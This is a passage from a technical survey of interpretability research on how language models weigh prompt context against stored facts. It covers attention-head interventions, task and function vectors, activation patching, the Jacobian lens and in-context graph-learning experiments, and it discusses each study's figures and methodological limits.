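
Where a model recalls a fact varies with the model, the subject and the relation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers matter more in Qwen-based models than in GPT-style ones. When the subject is a single token, part of the recall happens at the word right after it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how specific a relation is predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. Results from one model and one relation may therefore not carry over to others, which matters for experiments on conflicts between context and stored facts because many of them use capital cities.

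### Adding a false statement

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the real capital 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the real capital if the country appeared often in its training text. It was also less likely to repeat the prompt's city if that city was common, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir, which simple copying would not predict.

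Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each of the model's 384 heads favoured "Warsaw" over "London". They called heads that favoured Warsaw memory heads and those that favoured London in-context heads. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant. The best result came from multiplying the output of a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, which raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

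Changing one head has an impressively large effect, but a multiplier of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution, so that it counts against the answer it used to support, whereas zero would only switch the head off. Answers from the prompt rose by 60 percentage points while memorised answers fell by only 39, so about a third of the gain came from prompts on which the model had given neither city. Shifting the model towards memorised answers was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised them only to 50%.

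Yu and colleagues also found that the head's strongest outputs were mostly geographical words. When they applied the same change to a broader set of facts, answers from the context and answers from stored facts both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. The head therefore seems to supply geographical information rather than control how much the model relies on stored facts.

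Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where the stored answer and the prompt's answer meet in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The last position first received information from the question. In the middle to late layers, it then retrieved the stored capital through the country's name in the false statement and copied the false capital from the same statement. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the right answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country made it less likely. Jin and colleagues concluded that the conflict arises where the model combines the retrieved and copied information.

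In another experiment, the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the subject. An answer that matches stored knowledge may therefore have been copied from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues then removed the heads that worked against whichever source they wanted the model to use. On average across eight models, this raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. They selected the heads using data on capital cities, and called them universal because the method also worked for official languages, countries and continents. But all of these relations are geographical, so heads that specialise in geography would produce the same result. The method also worked better for some relations than for others.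 In GPT-2 XL, removing heads to favour memory raised its use from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

### Heads that change roles

Both studies mostly used a single false sentence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) added a harder version in which a whole passage supports the false claim with invented details. Its benchmark, which later work calls ParaConflict, also covers topics outside geography, such as which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book.

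In Gemma-2b, Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a full passage:

| Head removed | Change after one sentence | Change after a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
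| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The numbers are changes in the probability of the false answer. After a passage, removing either of the last two heads also made the true answer more likely, whereas after one sentence it had made the true answer less likely. Two of the four heads therefore switched sides, even though the question and the two possible answers were of the same kind. (Li and colleagues call these four "context heads". Since removing them helped the false answer in the prompt, Jin and colleagues would call them memory heads. The reversal is the same under either name.)

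Interventions that worked alone also interfered with each other. With the full passage in the prompt, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small transformer that they constructed to recall facts and also to copy with an induction circuit. One head in its second layer does both jobs. It gives the stored fact if

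exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

and otherwise copies from the prompt. C₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject and C₄ how strongly it then promotes the stored fact, while C₁ and C₃ do the same for the token to be copied. Copying also needs a head in the first layer. If copying normally wins, removing either head stops it, so each one tested alone looks like a context head. But once the first-layer head is gone, the second one can only recall the fact. Removing both therefore destroys the recall that the researcher wanted to strengthen.

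To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues ran the model twice. They saved the outputs of selected heads during a normal run, then added scaled copies of those outputs during a second run. When the prompt included a passage supporting the false claim, this method raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it reached without any conflict. A single-run version reached 52.7%. The true answers came from the model itself, so the passage had not erased the stored facts. This result favours the view that context selects among stable representations, at least for simple facts.

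The results also show the risk of treating a head's role as fixed. When Li and colleagues applied the pruning method of Jin and colleagues to Gemma, the model's accuracy on prompts without a conflict fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on those about book authors. If the pruned heads only copied false statements, removing them should not have lowered accuracy on these prompts. In Llama 2, however, the average loss was only about two percentage points, so the roles may be easier to separate in some models.

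A head's weights limit what it can do, as the geography head in Pythia shows. But what the head attends to and whether its output supports the stored answer depend on activations from earlier layers. The term "memory head" is therefore best understood as describing a head's role across a set of similar prompts.

### How wording decides the winner

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and five other relations from ParaConflict. Larger models generally relied more on memory, as Yu and colleagues had found, but small changes to the prompt often mattered more than size:

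| Change to the prompt | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Q: … A:" replaced by "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Qwen3-14B | Memorised answers rise from 0% to 95% |
| 128 tokens about plant cells added after the false statement | Pythia-2.8B | Answers from the prompt rise from 29% to 93% |
| The same addition | Ministral-3 3B Base | Answers from the prompt fall by 38.8 points |
| The plant text moved to before the false statement | Pythia-2.8B | Answers from the prompt fall from 92.5% to 40.7% |
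| False statement given twice | All Pythia sizes | Answers from the prompt reach 85% to 97% |

The words "Of course" account for only part of the change in the first row. Most of it came from dropping the question-and-answer format, since Qwen3-14B already gave 71% memorised answers with just "The capital of Poland is". The result for the plant text is harder to explain. In Pythia-2.8B, the false statement was more effective further from the question than right before it, whereas a bias toward recent text would have the opposite effect.

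Other factors had less consistent effects. The frequency of a country's name predicted the use of memory in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Post-training reduced the use of memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models. Only a passage supporting the false claim had the same effect in all 31 models, increasing answers from the prompt by a median of 19 points.

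A model can also follow the prompt because it has no stored fact that contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement. A false statement about a book's author therefore creates no conflict between context and stored facts in these models.

Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's activations into scores for the two answers, without intervening on heads. The scores separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the streams merge late. All the prompts were plain text, without the format that chat models expect, and models could generate only ten tokens. The percentages may therefore be a poor guide to how Qwen3 or Ministral behaves as an assistant.

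One variation changed the false statement into a true one, "The capital of Poland is not London". In Pythia-12B, this reduced the preference for London by 42 points. In Pythia-160M, it made little difference, as if the presence of the word "London" mattered more than the meaning of the sentence.

### Context that contradicts nothing

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* that changing the context can easily redirect the recall of facts in open models, even if the change leaves the factual meaning intact. They suggest that certain words act as clues for an associative memory, regardless of what the surrounding sentence means. They showed how this could work in a one-layer transformer, where attention gathers the clues and the value matrix stores their associations with the answer.

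A word in the context can become a more likely answer even if it is unrelated to the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" after a sentence about bananas, a sentence about the capital of Canada, or a single random word such as "Promotion". The word from the context became more likely as an answer in every case, often by a factor of 10 to 100. They call this effect contextual entrainment. Unlike an induction circuit, it does not require the text before the word to be repeated.

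Most of these words started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, so even a hundredfold increase rarely makes one the top answer. The size of the increase also depends on meaning, as "bananas are green" raised the probability of "green" more than "bananas are white" raised that of "white". Related context can also improve the answer. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia made it favour "Spanish" instead.

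To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a mask that switched heads in Llama-3.1-8B on or off. Unlike tests of one head at a time, this searches for a set of heads that work together. The training rewarded a larger gap between the correct word and the distracting one, and penalised the number of heads switched off. For questions about capitals, it selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads:

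| Measure | Intact, no context | Intact, distracting context | 36 heads off, distracting context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |
| Lead of the correct word (difference in scores) | 10.8 | 7.7 | 13.2 |

With the 36 heads switched off, the distracting word fell most of the way back to its original rank, and the correct word's lead was larger than without any context. This is probably because a sentence about another country's capital also shows that the question calls for a capital, and the model kept that benefit while losing most of the distraction. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy by no more than about three percentage points on translation and spelling tasks with examples in the prompt. Context therefore does make recent words more likely, but this effect does not explain in-context learning in general.

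The search selected between 30 and 110 heads, depending on the relation, and the sets only partly overlapped. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence against the fixed memory and context heads proposed by Jin and colleagues. If many heads have the same function, separate searches could also pick different ones by chance, but repeated searches on the same relation gave fairly stable results.

Entrainment also complicates the experiments on false capitals. Pythia may answer "London" because it is using the prompt's claim about Poland, or just because the word's appearance in the prompt made it more likely. A prompt that mentions London without connecting it to Poland would help separate these explanations.

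### Retrieval heads and contextual heads

In a long prompt, a head has to attend to the useful passage before it can copy from it. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions that each came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 heads by how strongly each attended to that document while the model answered, and called the highest-ranked ones contextual heads.

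The researchers then changed how much attention these heads gave to the relevant document. If a head gives the document a share π of its attention, the intervention changes this to π^τ and rescales the rest so the total stays at one. With τ = 0.1, a share of 20% becomes 85%. Increasing attention this way in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model reached when it saw only the relevant document. A very large τ removed almost all attention to the document and lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% the model reached with only irrelevant documents. Increasing attention in up to 20 randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

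Reaching 91.6% requires knowing in advance which document contains the answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained "focus directions", which are vectors added to a head's queries and keys to increase attention to relevant text, whichever document it is in. They are steering vectors applied inside a head instead of to the residual stream. They raised accuracy to at most 67.1%, and accuracy dropped to 45.8% when they were too strong. Most of the added attention was shifted away from the first tokens of the prompt, where heads tend to put attention that isn't used elsewhere.

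Earlier work had identified retrieval heads, which copy tokens from the input to the output. Zhu and colleagues found that only 5 of the top 20 retrieval heads in the Llama model were also among the top 20 contextual heads. This is still more overlap than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. Retrieval heads occur throughout the layers, while contextual heads are mostly in the middle and later ones. The two kinds of head differ partly by definition, since a head can attend to a whole document without copying any particular word from it.

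### What changing a head can show

If switching off a head changes an answer, the answer depended on that head in that prompt. This does not show that the head stored the fact or selected between the context and stored facts. It may have supplied something that a later layer needed, as the first-layer head does in Li and colleagues' constructed transformer. Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Replacing it with the head's average output, or with its output from a similar prompt, reduces this risk.

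If disabling a head changes nothing, other heads may have done the same work, as with the six that Rivière and Trott disabled. Such redundancy is common in factual recall, according to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). Blocking attention has a similar weakness, since the information may already have reached another position in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in several layers at once, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

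Scaling a head's output shows what it can do at that strength, but a multiplier such as −0.7 is far outside the normal range, so the result may not reflect what the head does in ordinary use. A fairer test would take the head's output from a prompt that mentions no false capital and insert it, unscaled, into one that does. If this changed the answer from London to Warsaw, and similar swaps worked for single sentences, long passages and facts outside geography, the case for calling it a memory head would be much stronger.

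## Experiments that move a task or a concept between prompts

Activation patching can also show what an activation carries from one prompt to another. Suppose a model continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". If a researcher copies a vector from that run into a run on "Corn →" alone and the model again produces "Yellow", the vector carried something from the examples. If the same vector also makes the model continue "Plum →" with "Purple", it carried the task of naming a colour and not just one answer.

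### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran this experiment on seven open models with 18 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a French word. A vector from the end of the "Corn" prompt might already contain the answer, so they used a stand-in query:

1. They ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. This is the task vector.
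2. They ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples.
3. At the same layer of the second run, they replaced the arrow's activation with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

Because the first run did not include "Corn" and the second did not include the examples, the model could not carry over the answer or copy from the examples. It still kept about 80% to 90% of its usual accuracy. Without examples or a task vector, its accuracy was 10% to 20%.

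Hendel and colleagues then left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another:

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the first task, no insertion | Accuracy on the second task, with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

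The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly followed the inserted vector. The list tasks are the most informative because both take their answers from the same list, so the vector must carry more than a preference for certain words.

Hendel and colleagues also scored each token in the vocabulary against the French-to-English vector of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "English", which was not in the prompt, but also "Mason" and "Santi", which have no obvious connection to translation. Every task had a single-token answer, so the results may not extend to harder tasks with longer answers.

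### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with that average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
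3. They chose the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added up their averages for the task in question.

The sum is the function vector. In form it is a steering vector, and Choraria and colleagues' context vector for Llama-3-8B is a simpler relative. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers gave these average accuracies on six tasks:

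| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its normal ability the vector restored. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it performs about as well as the examples. With the vector and no examples, Llama 2 comes fairly close to that standard, while GPT-J falls well short.

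Shuffled examples pair the wrong words, but they still show the format and what kind of word the answer should be. Adding them to the prompt raised GPT-J's accuracy with the vector from 57.5% to 90.8%, so the vector alone seems to leave out part of what a normal prompt supplies.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

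Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. If the vector only raised the scores of likely answers, it should have worked there too. Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers computations in later layers. On this reading, the vector becomes part of the effective query, and the antonym still has to come from the weights. This favours the view that context selects something the model already has.

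### The layer at which a task is settled

If a middle layer holds a finished description of the task, the model should not need the examples after that layer. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, tested this on translation between English and French. They gave four models a prompt with examples and, from a chosen layer onwards, blocked all attention to those examples. They repeated the test with every layer as the starting point.

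When the block began in an early layer, the models hardly translated. Starting it later improved the translations steeply over a few critical layers, with jumps of more than 20 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Beyond those layers, the examples made little difference. In the 32-layer Llama 7B, this point came around layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. It came between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM, but only around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, so the task is not always determined in the middle layers.

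To check whether the models had simply stopped needing attention to any earlier text at that point, Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence to be translated. This reduced translation quality unless the blocking began much later, and in GPT-Neo and Llama the quality never matched that of an unblocked run. The models therefore still needed to attend to that sentence after they had identified the task.

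These were ordinary prompts with nothing inserted, so the result is better evidence about normal processing than a transplant is. But it does not show that a single vector held the task, because attention could have spread the information over every token of the source sentence by the middle layers.

### What a single vector leaves out

Research from 2025 and 2026 examined how models combine several examples into one description of a task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that Gemma-2 2B first interprets each example using the ones before it, then combines the results in higher layers. The first step may matter more when examples are ambiguous. For example, "2 → 4" could mean doubling or squaring, but an earlier "3 → 9" rules out doubling.

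Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the function vector from many examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual examples.

A weighted sum has limits, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). In its theory, a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and can express only rank-one maps. A rank-one map has the form

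f(x) = (a · x) b

so every output is a multiple of the same vector b. Suppose "river" is (1, 0), "money" is (0, 1), and the task is to exchange them. To send river to money, b has to point along (0, 1). But then the map can only send money to a multiple of money, never to river. Task vectors did fail on tasks with one-to-one mappings that the same models handled with the examples in the prompt. Ordinary in-context learning must therefore use something more than one vector of this kind.

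In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that a probe could identify the task from single positions in Llama-3.2-3B with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at one such position never transferred the task to another prompt, in any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activations at the answers of all the examples at once, about 30% of the way through the model, transferred the task in up to 96% of cases.

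If every answer in the examples carries a copy of the task, replacing one copy leaves the others for later layers to use. This would explain why replacing one position is enough when the new prompt has no examples. It does not explain the conflict test by Hendel and colleagues, in which replacing one activation usually overrode a full set of conflicting examples. The two studies used different models, and the difference in their results suggests that a task's location varies more than the early results implied.

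Results also depend on the position and the model in other studies. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors mostly appear only at the colon before an answer, and could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a function vector for naming a word's general category, such as "fruit" for "mango", succeeded 90.2% of the time in a Gemma base model and 8.5% in a Llama one. The same paper found that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens cannot decode them, so readable words are not a reliable sign of a working vector. The logit lens, which Hendel and colleagues used when they found "English", applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation.

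### Separating the task from its pairings

Examples can show a model both the kind of task ("name a sport") and specific pairings ("Tim plays basketball"). In *Task Schema and Binding*, Chaeha Kim (2025) tried to move these separately between prompts, using activation patching in nine models.

Chaeha Kim tried to move the kind of task from a prompt that paired names with foods to one that paired names with sports. Kim took the output of a late feed-forward layer at the last token of the food prompt and inserted it into the sports prompt. The combined probability of 50 food words rose in every trial. A second experiment tried to move a specific pairing, using one prompt that matched Tim with basketball and another that matched him with tennis. Replacing the tennis prompt's whole residual stream at the last token with the basketball prompt's, after layer 22 of a 24-layer model, changed the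 answer to basketball in 62% of cases.

Chaeha Kim concludes that separate mechanisms handle tasks and pairings. The difference between 100% and 62% is weak evidence for this, because the first test counted any shift towards food as a success while the second required the exact answer. The interventions also overlap, since the residual stream includes the output of the feed-forward layers. By layer 22 of 24, the residual stream may hold little besides the finished answer, so the second test may have moved the answer rather than the pairing.

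The first result is more robust. Across eight models, inserting activations from a prompt of the same category preserved an average of 113.8% of the examples' effect, compared with 0.9% when the prompt came from a different category. But a vector that only favoured food words would also pass this test. A better test would compare two tasks with the same possible answers, such as naming a country's capital and naming the city where a landmark stands.

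Chaeha Kim also examined 11 cases in which the model failed to use a pairing correctly. In 8 of them, the model gave the answer from another example, and it never gave the answer it would have given without examples. This suggests that copying from the wrong example causes more of these failures than stored knowledge does, though 11 cases is a very small sample.

### Components for concepts and relations

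A factual question combines a concept, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital of". In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that represent each. From a handful of prompts, they found sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active together and grouped them into components.

Removing a component changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying another could make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. The effects of two amplified components also combined. For example, amplifying "China" and "language" in a prompt about the capital of France should produce "Chinese" if their effects combine. Each component captured its concept or relation more fully than a single feature did.

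Most concept components appeared in the first layer, while relation components were concentrated in later ones. This order agrees with the three steps of factual recall found by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in which the model adds information about the subject before it uses the relation. However, a first-layer component may represent little more than the word "France", since the model has hardly begun to add information about the country by then.

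Amplified components can be combined, so the model does not need a separate stored pattern for every question about every country. This supports the selection view.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for moving concepts without collecting example prompts for each one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens replaces those layers with their average effect:

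J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the last-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that shows how a small change in each number of h affects each number of h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions in 1,000 prompts and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The more an activation points along the "France" vector, the more likely the model is, on average, to output "France" now or later.

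To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each concept's vector the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if an activation contains 3 units of France and 0.5 of China, the swap leaves 0.5 of France and 3 of China. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered with the capital, language and continent of China. Anthropic also lists the national currency among the facts the model can recall from the same France pattern. The model therefore seems to use one representation of the country for several lookups, and the rest of the prompt determines which lookup it performs.

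The swap made the expected answer come first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. Doubling the strength raised this to 101, but a doubled swap does more than exchange two concepts. In the example above, it would leave −2 units of France and 5.5 of China. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so the method may have missed the representation the model was using.

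Swaps also worked on concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the spider vector with the ant vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, by about 17% of the model's depth, so it is unlikely that the spider vector worked only because it contained some of the answer "8".

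### The same fact on two routes

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a passage in Spanish that did not name the language, then replaced Spanish with French in the activations over the words of the question. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its answer for the word for "hello" became "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro became the franc. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

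The lens detected Spanish about equally often in all these tasks, so a representation can be present without affecting the answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, describes one route for automatic language processing and another for reports and flexible reasoning.

Some of the difference may arise because the swap changed the question but not the passage. A model continuing the text could still attend to the unaltered Spanish words and build on them. To name an author, the model must work out the language and then look something up, and the swap could interfere with that step. The second route may therefore partly consist of copying and mixing recent text. Applying the same swap to the passage as well would help separate these explanations.

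Gurnee and colleagues also changed what appeared in the lens by putting different questions before the same passage. When the question was about when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. It did not appear when the model was asked only for the next word, although the model still continued in the right tense. Since the passage was the same, only the earlier question could have caused the difference. This is direct evidence that context affects which information a model makes available in a form the lens can detect.

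Gurnee and colleagues also tested an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This resembles a Hopfield network, which settles on one stored memory instead of returning a blend. No real text contains such a mixed embedding, but the model might process an ambiguous word in a similar way.

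### Active features and used features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from May, describes a simpler case of a feature that is active but has no effect on the answer. A prompt about the colour of grass activated two features that both seemed to represent green, responding to similar text and directly promoting similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

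The first feature fed later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second fed features for the hex codes that specify colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So the model used this feature to answer the hex question, but did not need it for the question about grass.

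Downstream connections also helped predict which features would matter. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten groups of similar features. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random rankings would average 0.5. Given only the text that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381.

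Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, make a related argument with more formal machinery. They treat a feature as a query that every later layer answers in its own way. In simplified form, the effect of a feature with direction v on the scores of possible output tokens is

scores = Uᵀ(v + J₁v + J₂v + …)

Here U is the unembedding matrix, and each J gives a later layer's response to a small amount of v. The logit lens keeps only the first v. The full method also includes chains of responses through several layers, and a second version works backwards to find which inputs activate a feature. The method computes the responses on a particular input, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over many contexts. A feature in this sense is only one part of the effective query.

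To test the method, Lee and colleagues compared the 25 tokens it predicted each feature would promote with the 25 that rose most under steering. In GPT-2 Small the overlap was 15.2%, or fewer than four tokens on average, against 12.6% for the logit lens. In Qwen-3-1.7B it was 9.4% against 8.3%. The method was much better at predicting which tokens activate a feature, with 39.3% against 11.7% in GPT-2 Small.

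Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. For each of the 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the later layer's response from a feature in the earlier layer. Matrices for the same later layer had similar column spaces, whichever layer the feature came from. But the column space of W contains the responses W can produce, while its row space determines what W reads from a feature. As defined, the comparison may show only that each layer writes to its own subspace, which leaves the claim about reading untested.

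### Does a transplant show the normal mechanism?

A successful transplant shows that a vector is sufficient to produce the behavior in the new prompt. To show that the model normally relies on the vector, a researcher also needs evidence that ordinary prompts produce it at a similar strength and that removing it from them harms the answer. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues meet the strength requirement because they are unscaled copies of ordinary activations, but the steering vectors that Shih and colleagues studied were far longer than the normal difference between prompts.

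Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, provides evidence closer to normal use. Wessel studied a circuit that applies abstract rules to arbitrary tokens, and detected it well before the models had enough examples to succeed. The circuit's heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Moving activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and moving them into prompts with one example raised it from 17% to 88%. Some of these transfers worked between prompts that shared no tokens, so copying particular words cannot explain them. In this case, the examples seem to strengthen a process that already exists.

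Failed transplants are harder to interpret. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) inserted a task vector into a model that could not combine the information in its examples, and accuracy stayed at chance. The paper concludes that the model lacked the necessary computation, since a transplant can only move a computation that the model already has. Training extra parameters at the relevant layer helped, which supports this conclusion. But Cheng and Zhang's results show that a transplant can also fail when it changes too few positions.

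A transplant also reveals little about how the later layers carry out the task. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that task and function vectors do not by themselves distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input. The antonym vector is the same for "hot" and "tall", so the later layers have to produce "cold" in one case and "short" in the other.

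Unlike most such experiments, the one by Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens when one route for a swap's effect is blocked. They built vectors for unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a lens part, made of at most 25 lens vectors, and a remainder with most of the variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the lens part at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the lens part.

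They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Insertion and removal thus both provide evidence for questions like the one about the spider.

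Swapping the lens representation of France for that of China changes the capital that the model names, yet Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without these representations. The word "France" is still in the prompt after the ablation, and most of its representation lies outside the lens vectors, so the model may be able to recall Paris in another way. Unlike the ablation, the swap adds a competing country, so it shows that the lens representation can redirect the lookup, but not that the model normally relies on it to recall a capital.

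## An artificial task: random walks on a graph of words

The transplant experiments mostly moved concepts and tasks that the models had learned in training. To test whether context can also rewrite a representation, researchers need relationships that exist only in the prompt. Most of them use the same artificial task, in which a model reads a long sequence of ordinary words and a hidden layout determines which words can follow which.

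### A grid of unrelated words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The grid forms a graph in which each word is a node, and edges link it to its neighbours, the words directly above, below, left and right. A random walk starts at one word and moves to a neighbour at each step. The model receives only the resulting list of words. Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to the neighbours of the latest word.

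A word's activation differs from one occurrence to the next, so at each point in the sequence Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations at a given layer over the last 50 tokens. This gave 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the averages along the first two components gives a two-dimensional picture of how the words relate to each other.

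Early in the sequence, the plot of Llama-3.1-8B's word representations did not resemble the grid. After enough context, the representations of the 16 words at layer 26 of 32 formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The plotted grid was wider in the middle than at the border, probably because a random walk visits an inner word, which has four neighbours, twice as often as a corner word, which has two.

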